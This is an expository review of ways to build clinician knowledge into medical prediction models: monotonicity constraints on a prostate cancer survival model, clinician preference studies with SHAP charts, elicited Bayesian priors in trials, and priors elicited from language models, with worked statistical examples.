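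They drew partial dependence plots to see what a trained model had learned. For T stage, they set every patient in the test set to the lowest stage, left the other features unchanged and averaged the model's predictions, then repeated this for each higher stage. If the average rises from one stage to the next, for example from 74% to 75%, the model violates the clinicians' rule.

Even with 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained trees reversed the expected relationship with survival for T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern. The reversals occurred in ranges with plenty of patients as well as in sparse ones. The constraints removed them, and the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77.

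The researchers then repeated the comparison on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. With only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model ranked the test patients better. A set of 100 contains about 25 deaths, too few to establish nine directions, so the clinicians' rules add information. With 300 or more patients, the two models ranked patients equally well. The study reports only the AUC and average precision, which both measure ranking, so the effect of the constraints on calibration is unknown.

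The models still behaved differently. The study measured the average gap between their predicted probabilities, and how often they disagreed about which of two patients was more likely to survive. Both measures fell as the training sets grew, but they leveled off above zero. Some of the remaining gap could be ordinary variation between models, and comparing two unconstrained models trained on different samples would have helped show how much.

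### What happens when the rules are reversed

Vallon and colleagues tested whether almost any constraint could be added to an underspecified model without harming it. They reversed all nine rules, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other constrained variables. The resulting model did significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every training set size. They conclude that constraints have to come from reliable knowledge.

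The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the nine directions together mostly agree with the data. Constraints that run against the data tend to leave flat effects, as in the bladder cancer model, so the reversed model was probably close to one that had lost all nine features. One of those features was age, and a model that cannot use age will predict ten-year survival poorly for men in their sixties and seventies. The test provides little evidence about any single rule, because a set of eight correct rules and one wrong one would almost certainly pass.

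It also does not show that the clinicians knew anything the model could not learn from the data. With 300 or more patients, the unconstrained model ranked people as well as the constrained one. Reversing or lifting one constraint at a time would be more informative, especially if the researchers looked at the patients whose predictions changed.

### Is the PSA rule right?

The rule about PSA is the most open to doubt. More cancer usually means more PSA, and a high reading is usually a bad sign. But some highly abnormal tumors seem to produce little PSA, so a man can have aggressive cancer even when his blood test shows a low level.

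Mahal, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical and Genomic Characterization of Low–Prostate-specific Antigen, High-grade Prostate Cancer*, studied 494,793 men from the same National Cancer Database and 136,113 from a second registry program, SEER. They estimated hazard ratios, which here compare the rate of death from prostate cancer with the rate among men of similar grade whose PSA was between 4.1 and 10:

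| PSA (ng/ml) | Gleason 7 or lower | Gleason 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 0.41 | 2.70 |
| 2.6 to 4.0 | 1.38 | 1.97 |
| 4.1 to 10.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.1 to 20.0 | 2.28 | 1.36 |
| Over 20.0 | 4.61 | 2.56 |

In high-grade disease the risk curve is U-shaped, and men with the lowest PSA did about as badly as those with the highest. In lower-grade disease the risk mostly rises with PSA, as the clinicians said (the 0.41 could easily be due to chance).

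Recording errors could produce a similar pattern. If a clerk enters a PSA of 25 as 2.5, a man with advanced cancer is counted in the low-PSA group, which is small enough for a few such mistakes to matter. However, SEER has since reviewed its cases from 2004 through 2013 and corrected the PSA errors, and the pattern is still there. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Clinical feature and gene expression analysis in low prostate-specific antigen*, analyzed 365,558 SEER patients. Among men with high-grade cancer, those with a PSA of 2.5 or less died of it at about 1.5 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for age, stage and treatment.

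The biological explanation is less settled. Mahal and colleagues found somewhat more activity of genes typical of neuroendocrine tumors, a rare and aggressive type, in high-grade cancers with low PSA. Zhang and colleagues note that direct tests for one marker of these tumors have not shown a link with PSA. In *Prostate-specific antigen levels of ≤4 and >4 ng/mL*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2021) recommend looking for these rare tumors when a man has a Gleason score of 9 or 10 and a PSA of 4 or less.

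The prostate model predicts death from any cause, which dilutes the effect because many of these men die of causes other than prostate cancer. *Comparison of survival in patients with low vs. intermediate prostate-specific antigen concentrations* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares deaths from any cause among 233,554 SEER patients with a PSA of 10 or less. In high-grade disease, a PSA of 4 or less was associated with a death rate 18% to 35% higher than a PSA between 4 and 10, depending on T stage. In lower-grade disease, it was associated with a 9% lower death rate at stage T1 and no clear difference at other stages.

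So the direction of PSA's effect on survival depends on the grade, and a hard constraint does not allow for that. Suppose 60% of men with a Gleason score of 9 and a PSA of 6 survive ten years. If a PSA of 2 raises the death rate by 20% throughout the ten years, survival among otherwise similar men with a PSA of 2 is $0.6^{1.2} \approx 54\%$. The constrained model has to predict at least as high a chance of survival for them as for the men with a PSA of 6, so it will overestimate their survival by about six percentage points.

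This could hardly have affected the AUC, because only 0.69% of the men in the National Cancer Database part of Mahal's study had both high-grade cancer and a PSA of 2.5 or less. The same share of the prostate study's test set would be about 120 of 17,087 men. The equal AUCs therefore don't support the PSA rule, but they also don't show that the unconstrained model had learned the exception. Its uneven PSA curve may have been noise, and a partial dependence plot can't show whether the model had learned the exception, because the plot averages over all grades.

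The rule is good for most patients but probably wrong for a small group with a poor prognosis. Vallon and colleagues do not discuss this exception. They surveyed clinicians about general directions, and a clinician answering such a question is likely to think of typical patients. Asking "for which patients would this be false?" might have revealed the exception. To handle it, a developer can drop the PSA constraint and keep the other eight, or split PSA into two features by grade and constrain only the one for lower-grade disease.

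### Impossible patients and missing survivors

The partial dependence plot for T stage is affected by correlated features, because the model also includes the stage group. Under the staging rules of 2004 and 2005, a T4 tumor put a patient in group IV. The calculation sets every patient to T4 but leaves the stage group unchanged, and almost all of these men were in group II. The right-hand end of the plot therefore describes men with a T4 tumor and stage II cancer, a combination the staging rules don't allow. The model had no such patients to learn from, and a strange prediction for them would not harm any real patient.

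A fairer check would change both features together, as happens when a real cancer is more advanced. Some violations would still count, because a man can move between several T1 and T2 subdivisions without leaving group II, so a reversal there concerns real patients.

Even the stage rule has less support in registry data than one might expect. Among the high-grade patients studied by Mei and colleagues, men with T2 and T3 tumors had adjusted death rates 15% and 10% lower than men with T1 tumors. Zhang and colleagues also found slightly fewer cancer deaths at T2 than at T1. These results are more likely an artifact of surgery than evidence that larger tumors improve survival. Pathologists who examine a removed prostate do not use the T1 category, so surgical patients tend to end up at T2 or above, and surgeons prefer to operate on healthier men. The prostate model uses the clinical stage, which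 doctors assign before treatment, so this artifact should affect it less. Where the artifact does affect the data, the clinicians' rule would be the better guide.

The researchers' definition of ten-year survival could create similar artifacts. They dropped every man last recorded by the hospital as alive less than ten years after treatment, because nobody knew what happened to him afterward. But they kept every man who died within ten years, so deaths are overrepresented.

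If hospitals lost touch with the same share of survivors at every stage, predicted survival would be too low but the order of the stages would be right. Suppose instead that they lose touch more often with men who had early cancer and need fewer appointments:

| | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Men treated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Die within ten years | 200 | 240 |
| Survive | 800 | 760 |
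| Survivors lost to follow-up | 240 | 76 |
| True survival | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Survival in the remaining records | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The later stage now appears to have better survival. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this happened in the prostate data. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusions may have introduced some bias, but do not expect it to matter much for a study of model behavior. It could matter, because the bias is one possible cause of the behavior they set out to correct. The test set is missing the same men, so restoring the true order with a constraint would not improve the AUC. Standard survival analysis avoids the problem by counting each man for as long as the hospital followed him.

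### Choosing between two explanations

A survey can only collect rules that clinicians can state. Showing them a particular patient might draw on knowledge they cannot put into words, as it did with the neonatal nurses. Two percentages alone are hard to choose between, so Vallon and colleagues used SHAP values to show clinicians how each model had arrived at its number.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides one prediction among the patient's features:

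$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_m$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and each other $\phi_j$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds to or subtracts from the prediction for this patient. The method calculates that amount by supplying the patient's feature values to the model one at a time, measuring how much the prediction changes when feature $j$ is added, and averaging this change over every possible order of the features.

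Suppose a model has two features and predicts 75% survival on average. For one patient, it predicts 55% from his age alone, 65% from his stage alone and 40% from both. Adding age first lowers the prediction by 20 points, and then adding stage lowers it by another 15. In the other order, stage lowers it by 10 points and age by another 25. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of its two effects, which is −22.5 points for age and −12.5 for stage. These add up to the 35-point drop from 75% to 40%.

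The SHAP distance between two models for one patient is the sum of the differences between their SHAP values, ignoring signs. If a second model gave the same patient −25 for age and +3 for stage, the distance would be 2.5 + 15.5 = 18 points, provided both models had the same average prediction. (The distances in the study average around 5. For boosted trees, SHAP usually works in log-odds, the scale on which the trees add up their scores, and values of that size fit this better than probabilities.)

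Six clinicians each watched a ten-minute video, answered ten questions to check that they understood the charts, and then compared two models' predictions for 36 patients, making 216 comparisons in total. For each patient they saw two bar charts side by side, one from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model, in random order. Each chart showed its model's five most important features and whether each one raised or lowered predicted survival. The clinicians picked the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did not know how the models differed.

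All the models were trained on sets of 400 patients, a size at which the two types perform about equally well but behave differently. The researchers randomly chose nine pairs of models from the quarter of 150 such pairs with the largest SHAP distances. Half of the patients they picked came from the top quarter on a SHAP measure. These choices made differences easier to spot than they would be in an ordinary sample.

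The main analysis was a logistic regression of the choice on the SHAP distance, adjusted for the pair of models. The coefficient was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by $e^{0.2947} \approx 1.34$. The standard error implies a 95% interval for this multiplier of about 1.03 to 1.76. Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when they differ enough, and so that training on such choices may be feasible.

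According to the appendix, clinicians chose the constrained model for only 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, 95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They showed no overall preference for it, even though it followed rules from their own specialty. Their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose it and 2.65 when they did not.

A positive slope is compatible with an even split overall, but together they fit poorly with the researchers' interpretation. If clinicians could recognize the better model only when the charts differed a lot, they should have guessed when the charts were similar, splitting about evenly, and favored the constrained model as the distance grew. Its overall share would then have been above half. A rising curve with an average just below half must lie below half at the shorter distances, which means clinicians tended to choose the unconstrained model there. This may be chance, or they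 may have distrusted constrained charts in which a flattened feature had dropped out of the top five.

The slope is also fragile. The average SHAP distance was 5.42 for patients where the clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 where they chose the other. Judging from the reported intervals, that difference is about one standard error, so the significant result depends on the adjustment for model pairs. That adjustment is reasonable, but the analysis did not also adjust for clinician, even though each of the six made 36 choices and may have had consistent habits. The result held in other types of regression, so the choice of formula probably doesn't explain it, but chance still could.

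Only one clinician judged each patient, so it is impossible to tell whether the even split means that clinicians disagreed with one another, were mostly guessing, or had good reasons for preferring each model in different patients. Comparing two specialists' choices on the same charts would have shown whether those choices reflected shared knowledge or personal taste. The low-PSA exception would be a good reason to reject a constrained prediction, but it occurs in only 0.69% of patients, which would be one or two of the 216.

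The charts may also be a poor way to reveal a broken rule. Monotonicity is about how a prediction changes with a feature, whereas a SHAP bar shows the contribution of one value in one patient. A clinician would notice if a very high PSA raised predicted survival, but would not see a small reversal between a PSA of 6 and 7.

### From choices to a trained model

Had the preferences been clear, the next step would have been to turn them into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a number $r$ and assumes that

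$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

People choose $A$ half the time when the scores are equal and about 60% of the time when $A$'s score is 0.4 higher. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

If each type of model gets a single score, the constrained type scores $\ln(103/113) \approx -0.09$ relative to the other on the prostate data. Training on these scores would push a model very slightly away from the clinicians' rules.

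A useful system would need to score each prediction separately. A second model, the reward model, takes in a patient's features and the SHAP chart and returns $r$. Training adjusts it to make the clinicians' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

The developer could then retrain the prediction model to do well on two things at once, for instance by minimizing

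$$\text{error on the data} - \lambda \times \text{average reward}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the clinicians' preferences count against the recorded outcomes. A simpler option, well suited to underspecification, is to train many models, discard those with a worse test score and keep the one with the highest reward.

The formula makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that a single number captures the preference and that it doesn't matter who is choosing. Both are doubtful here, because one oncologist may look mainly at the treatment and another at the grade. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model for each person. This avoids mixing their preferences but requires many choices from each person, and thirty-six per clinician would be little data for this.

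Vallon and colleagues leave it to future research to train a reward model and use it to improve a prediction model. No one seems to have since trained an outcome model on clinicians' choices, though the literature is scattered enough that such a model may exist.

There is much more evidence on language models, and it suggests caution about what clinicians' choices measure. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blinded choices between medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The most preferred model received failing grades on 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 6.8% for the second least preferred model. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures cannot establish which is safer. But when the researchers compared the two answers within each choice, differences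 in length, clarity and completeness predicted which answer clinicians chose slightly better than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did.

A reward model trained on SHAP charts could go wrong in the same way, by learning which charts look familiar to an oncologist. For language models, Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's preference before calculating the ranking if the clinician rates the other answer as safer or more accurate. Outcome models allow a stricter check, because the outcome eventually becomes known. The prostate researchers already had the outcomes for all 216 patients, so they could have tested whether the predictions their clinicians chose were closer to what happened, but they report no such comparison.

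## Elicited priors: turning belief into a probability distribution

An elicited prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity. Researchers obtain it by questioning experts in a structured way before using the data. It records the direction and size of the effect a clinician expects and how sure they are of it, whereas a monotonicity constraint uses only the direction. Researchers can then use the data to revise the prior, as Altendorf and colleagues would have liked to do with their constraints.

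### Bayes' rule for one coefficient

Many clinical prediction models are logistic regressions, which calculate a patient's risk $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the outcome. If $x_1$ is 1 for patients with a symptom and 0 for everyone else, the symptom multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$ when the other features stay the same. This factor is the odds ratio, and the coefficient $\beta_1$ is its logarithm.

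An ordinary regression estimates $\beta_1$ from the data alone. A Bayesian regression starts from a prior distribution and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\beta_1\mid\text{data}) \propto p(\text{data}\mid\beta_1)\times p(\beta_1)$$

The term on the left is the posterior distribution. A value of $\beta_1$ has a high posterior probability if the experts found it plausible and it makes the recorded outcomes likely.

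The calculation is short when both sources of information follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the prior has mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and the data give an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{m_0/s_0^2 + b/s^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/s^2}$$

The posterior mean is an average that weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The posterior's precision is the sum of the sources' precisions.

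Suppose experts believe that a symptom doubles the odds of death, and are 95% sure that the odds ratio lies between 1.2 and 3.33. On the log scale the mean is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is $(\ln 3.33 - \ln 1.2)/3.92 = 0.261$. The hospital's own records point the other way, with an odds ratio of 0.8, or −0.223 on the log scale, and a standard error of 0.40. The experts' precision is $1/0.261^2 = 14.7$ and that of the data is $1/0.40^2 = 6.25$, so the posterior mean is

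$$\frac{14.7\times 0.693 + 6.25\times(-0.223)}{14.7+6.25} \approx 0.42$$

which is an odds ratio of about 1.52. If the hospital had ten times as many patients and the same estimate, the precision of the data would be 62.5 and the odds ratio would fall to about 0.95.

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.00 | 1.20 to 3.33 |
| Data | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Combined | 1.52 | 0.99 to 2.33 |
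| Combined, ten times the data | 0.95 | 0.76 to 1.19 |

A hard constraint that the symptom may not lower the risk would have given an odds ratio of exactly 1 in both cases.

The experts' opinion outweighs the data at first because it is 2.3 times as precise. If the hospital's estimate came from 200 patients, the opinion carries about as much weight as data from another 470 patients. The experts' stated certainty therefore matters as much as their best guess. If they had still said 2.0 but given an interval twice as wide on the log scale, from 0.72 to 5.56, the combined odds ratio would have been 1.12 instead of 1.52.

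A prior of this kind is also a soft constraint. The most probable value of $\beta_1$ is the one that minimizes

$$\text{error on the data} + \frac{(\beta_1-0.693)^2}{2\times 0.261^2}$$

so the experts, through the width of their interval, set the weight of the penalty that a developer would otherwise have to choose.

### From an opinion to a curve

Few clinicians have an opinion about the standard deviation of a log odds ratio, so an elicitor has to ask them questions they can answer and turn the answers into a distribution. The best-known procedure is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software by statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes a meeting to plan the MYPAN trial that followed similar steps.

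MYPAN was a trial comparing two drugs for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million and is nearly always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. Doctors would prefer the safer drug, mycophenolate mofetil, unless its remission rate was more than 10 percentage points lower. A conventional trial would have needed 513 children per drug and well over 30 years. The organizers expected to find 40 children in four years, so they invited 15 specialists from across Europe and Turkey to a two-day meeting to say what they already believed about the two drugs.

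The meeting began with training. The statisticians briefly showed the doctors a jar of 60 pink and black blocks and asked them to estimate the most likely proportion of pink blocks and a value they were 75% sure the true proportion exceeded. Volunteers then drew five blocks at a time, and everyone watched the posterior distribution change on a screen.

Next, each doctor privately answered the same two questions about the remission rate on cyclophosphamide, and two more about how the drugs compared. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk of anchoring, in which people fix on an initial number and adjust too little from it. If a senior professor says "70%" first, the other answers are likely to cluster around 70%.

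Experts can also express their beliefs by distributing chips. In *A Risk Assessment of Antibiotic Pan-Drug-Resistance in the UK*, each expert spread ten chips over ten equal bins between 0 and 1. Suppose a doctor judging a remission rate puts one chip on 40–50%, two on 50–60%, four on 60–70%, two on 70–80% and one on 80–90%. The chips have a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A statistician can match these with a beta distribution, a standard two-parameter curve for proportions, using $a \approx 11.7$ and $b \approx 6.3$. Updating the distribution only requires adding 1 to $a$ for each patient who goes into remission and 1 to $b$ for each one who does not. The doctor's opinion therefore carries as much weight as data from about 18 patients, about 12 of whom went into remission.

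This number, the effective sample size, is useful feedback. A doctor who has treated four such children can see that an opinion worth 18 patients is too confident unless it rests on other evidence. In the MYPAN meeting, the statisticians went through the curves with each doctor individually, and the doctors could change their answers until the curves looked right. Later, in the group discussion, the effective sample size was particularly influential in making the doctors less certain about the difference between the drugs.

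That discussion started with the doctors with extreme views. One had put the chance that mycophenolate was better at 63%, another at 10%. Some differences came from misreading the questions. The group considered the rest overnight and agreed on a joint distribution the next morning. In the Sheffield framework, when experts cannot agree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

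The statisticians then described a similar trial, MYCYC, in 140 patients, mostly adults, with a related disease. The doctors had to say how relevant it was before they learned its results, which were remission rates of 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate.

| | Before MYCYC | After MYCYC |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely remission rate, cyclophosphamide | 70% (90% interval 30 to 91) | 74% (51 to 86) |
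| Most likely remission rate, mycophenolate | 65% (21 to 90) | 71% (45 to 85) |
| Opinion on cyclophosphamide is worth | 5 patients | 17 patients |
| Opinion on the difference is worth | 39 patients per drug | 48 patients per drug |

The doctors knew little about how often either drug works but felt fairly sure that the two work about equally well. This second belief would outweigh the planned trial's data by more than two to one because the trial is very small, with only 20 children per drug. The belief is not especially strong. It carries about as much weight as a trial with 48 patients per drug, which would leave the odds ratio uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction.

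Hampson and colleagues argue that contradictory results would still change the conclusion, and a rough calculation supports this. In one of their hypothetical outcomes, 14 of 20 children on cyclophosphamide and 7 of 20 on mycophenolate reach remission. These data alone give an odds ratio of 0.23. Combining them with the prior raises it to about 0.57, which corresponds to remission rates of roughly 71% and 58%. The prior shrinks the gap from 35 percentage points to 13, which is still more than the 10 points the doctors were willing to accept.

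### Overconfidence and disagreement

Overconfident experts give intervals that are too narrow, and the narrower the interval, the more weight the model gives the prior. Suppose an expert's 95% intervals contain the truth only half the time. The intervals should be nearly three times as wide, so the model gives this expert's opinion more than eight times the weight it should.

Group agreement may make this worse. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reviews 20 elicitations in health economics. In 14, the researchers questioned experts separately and combined the answers mathematically. They sought a consensus in only three. One reason they gave was that consensus tends to make distributions too narrow. In a pilot study, it also produced an impossible answer, in which 70% of patients had healed by a certain time but half took longer than that to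 heal.

A consensus prior can be wide, however. Noor, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, gathered 11 British gastroenterologists to judge seven treatment options for fistulas (abnormal tunnels in the tissue) around the anus in Crohn's disease. The researchers banned discussion of the questionnaire before the one-to-one sessions and randomized the order of most of the drugs for each expert. They put intravenous infliximab first because they expected the experts to be most certain about it. The agreed one-year remission rate for infliximab was 58%, with a 90% interval from 9% to 96%. Treating every rate as equally likely would give 5% to 95%. The experts avoided overconfidence, but a prior this wide adds almost nothing to a new trial of the drug. Their prior for placebo, 22% with an interval from 5% to 46%, is more useful.

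When researchers combine separate opinions mathematically, the choice of formula has a large effect. Suppose one expert gives the odds ratio from the earlier example, 2.0 with an interval of 1.2 to 3.33, and another is equally certain but centers on 0.8. A linear pool averages the two probability curves:

$$p(\beta) = w_1 p_1(\beta) + w_2 p_2(\beta)$$

Averaging the experts' curves with equal weights gives a pooled 95% interval of 0.52 to 3.07, which preserves their disagreement. A logarithmic pool multiplies the curves instead and, if each expert gets full weight, gives an interval of 0.88 to 1.82, narrower on the log scale than either expert's own. The narrower interval is correct if each expert has seen separate evidence, but not if both have read the same papers.

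The main protocols differ in how much the experts talk to one another and who does the combining:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the opinions become one |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | Guided discussion after private answers | The group agrees on a distribution |
| Modified Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Mathematical average |
| Cooke | None required | Average weighted by test questions |
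| IDEA | Guided discussion, then private answers again | Average, sometimes weighted by test questions |

Cooke's method is the only one of the four that always tests how well the experts perform the task. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for several quantities whose true values the analysts know. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true value in ten should fall outside the 5th to 95th percentile range. The chance that at least six out of ten would fall outside is about 1 in 7,000. The method turns that kind of probability into a score for statistical accuracy and multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. As *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* explains, experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight.

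This fits Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted. Test questions that resemble the real one are hard to find. Soares and colleagues describe a good example, a forecast of antibiotic resistance whose ten test questions concerned the same resistance rates in earlier years. By contrast, *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* weighted its experts on a single test question, which can hardly distinguish skill from luck. A coefficient in a new prediction model may have no suitable test question, because nobody knows the true value of any similar coefficient.

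Clinicians sometimes disagree too widely for any of these methods to resolve their differences usefully. Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues report in *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis* (2001) that they gave up on using clinicians' priors to monitor a large trial because opinions varied so much.

### What happened when the results came in

A trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer shows an elicited prior meeting data that went against it. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, report that interviewers questioned ten clinicians and physicists before revealing any results. As a group, these experts gave neutrons a 28% chance of being worse than conventional radiotherapy. Their prior had a mean of 0.169 on a log scale where positive values favor neutrons, and it was worth 48 deaths. At the interim analysis, after 59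 deaths, the data gave −0.416, meaning that patients on neutrons were dying about one and a half times as fast. The combined estimate was

$$\frac{48\times 0.169 + 59\times(-0.416)}{48+59} \approx -0.15$$

and the probability that neutrons were worse had risen to 79%. The chance that they were better by enough to justify routine use was 0.4%. The investigators stopped enrolling patients, with the monitoring committee's approval.

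Earlier randomized trials had already pointed strongly toward harm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues turned the combined results of these trials into a second prior, with a mean of −0.569, which was much closer to the new data than the experts' opinion was. The experts may have had reasons to hope for better, because the earlier trials had used different doses.

In the CHART trials, researchers used clinicians' opinions to decide how long to keep collecting data. *Randomised multicentre trials of CHART vs conventional radiotherapy* (Saunders, Dische and colleagues, 1996) describes CHART, an intensive form of radiotherapy that delivers 36 small doses in 12 days instead of a course of six to seven weeks. One trial enrolled 563 patients with lung cancer and the other 918 with head and neck cancer. Before the trials opened, the researchers asked the participating clinicians how much difference they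 expected, and formed an enthusiastic prior and a sceptical prior from their answers.

Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials*, describe how the monitoring committee used the priors. If the results so far favored CHART, the committee asked whether they would convince a sceptic that CHART was worthwhile. If the results showed little difference, it asked whether they would convince an enthusiast that CHART was not worthwhile. The answer was no every year, and both trials ran to their planned end. A conventional stopping rule would probably have ended the lung trial early.

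The enthusiasts were right about lung cancer but not about head and neck cancer. *Experience with dose escalation using CHARTWEL* cites an update of the lung trial in which two-year survival was 29% with CHART and 20% without it, and the risk of death was 24% lower with CHART. *Physical and psychological symptoms of quality of life* reports no evidence of a difference in any major clinical outcome in head and neck cancer.

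The final lung result could have persuaded a moderate sceptic that CHART reduces the death rate. An invented prior for such a sceptic is centered on no effect, with a 5% chance that CHART cuts the death rate by more than a quarter. Combining this prior with a 24% reduction at the reported significance level (p = 0.004) gives a 19% reduction, with a 95% interval from 5% to 31%, which excludes zero.

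### Many coefficients at once

A prediction model has at least one unknown quantity for every feature, compared with one or two in a trial. The MYPAN group spent two days on a remission rate and a difference, whereas the prostate cancer model had 23 features. In a Bayesian network, each feature needs a separate distribution for every combination of the features that influence it, so a feature with three yes-or-no influences needs eight. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network* describes a survival model for pancreatic cancer built from distributions elicited from experts using the Sheffield method.

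Clinicians learn from whole patients, while a coefficient describes the effect of one feature with the others fixed. This mismatch is a worse problem for numerical priors because they specify the size of an effect as well as its direction. Adding tumor size to a model may halve the effect of cancer stage without changing its direction, and a prior elicited for the old model would then be wrong. Asking about patients instead of coefficients helps. If clinicians expect 20 deaths among 100 patients without a symptom and 33 among 100 who have it but are otherwise alike, the odds are 0.25 and 0.49, and the odds ratio is about 2. The clinicians must still be able to imagine two groups that are alike in everything else the model includes.

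Genomic models have far more features than any expert could discuss. In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) predicted how cancer cells from patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to drugs. They asked experts how particular genomic features affect the response to a drug, rather than requesting a full distribution. Their model uses each answer as evidence about the feature's coefficient, alongside the patient data, and a program picks the questions whose answers should help most.

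In data from 51 patients, the expert feedback reduced the prediction error by 8%. Choosing the questions this way cut the work to less than 30% of what a naive approach required. The gain is modest, and with so few patients some of it could be chance. The feedback also concerned genes and drugs, which experts know largely from laboratory research, so the result provides little evidence about the judgment clinicians acquire by treating patients.

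### Asking a language model instead

Language models can answer many questions about coefficients at almost no cost. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked several models to act as an expert and give a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient of a linear or logistic model. They worded each question 100 different ways and combined the answers into one distribution with a method much like the linear pool.

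The most interesting test was predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using data from sensors in their homes. The dataset covered 78 people and 371 days, each labeled with the result of a urine test for infection. It was private, so the language models could not have memorized it. With the elicited priors, the prediction model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labeled days, which would have saved more than six months of collecting urine results.

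The comparison was with a standard normal prior on each coefficient, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a weak opponent, as Zou and Liu (2026) show in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They tested newer language models against priors that are also centered on zero but let the data decide how strongly to pull the coefficients toward it. One of their data sets, on the progression of diabetes, also appears in the AutoElicit study. With 20 training patients, the typical errors were:

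| Prior | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.972 |
| Centered on zero, width set by the data | 0.852 |
| From a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.846 |

About 95% of the improvement over the standard normal prior therefore required no elicitation. On a breast cancer data set, the Claude prior reduced the error with 20 patients, but the gain was gone by 80, and a prior from a smaller Gemini model made predictions worse. Across 18 further problems, many of them outside medicine, the smaller model's priors clearly helped on six and hurt on four.

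Asking a language model the same question repeatedly does not help much. Zou and Liu found that errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across repeated answers, rewordings and models from different companies. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Multiplying the answers together, as in the logarithmic pool, therefore produces a prior that is narrowly concentrated around a shared error. AutoElicit's averaging avoids that false certainty, but the answers to its 100 wordings are not equivalent to the judgments of 100 experts.

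Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to report each feature's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other features fixed, a mistake one would expect from clinicians too. Their 95% intervals were also unreliable, containing between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients depending on the problem. Zou and Liu recommend centering the prior on a language model's best guess but estimating its width from the data, or mixing in a vaguer prior as protection.

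One response to these problems is a more demanding prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) has the language model propose at least two sets of priors for a heart disease model, give reasons and discuss the weaknesses of each. This makes the answers easier for a clinician to check, but a fluent reason doesn't guarantee an accurate number. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) applies the approach to survival analysis of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

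Whether such a prior contains clinicians' judgment depends on where the language model's information came from. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, Claude returned a standard normal prior every time, so the useful information came from what the names mean. The model need not have memorized that information. The smaller model got the direction of every effect right, though not the sizes, on three invented problems (two from engineering and one from economics) whose coefficients appear in no text. But whether a model recalls an answer or works it out, it starts from what people have written. It would have had little access to the neonatal nurses' cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature until someone interviewed the nurses.

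A summary of the literature can still be better than a panel of experts, as it would have been in the neutron trial. A language model that has read about low-PSA prostate cancer might also mention the exception that the survey of clinicians missed. Capstick and colleagues compared their priors with an uninformative prior rather than with priors elicited from clinicians, so their results do not show whether their priors or clinicians' would have been better for urinary infections.

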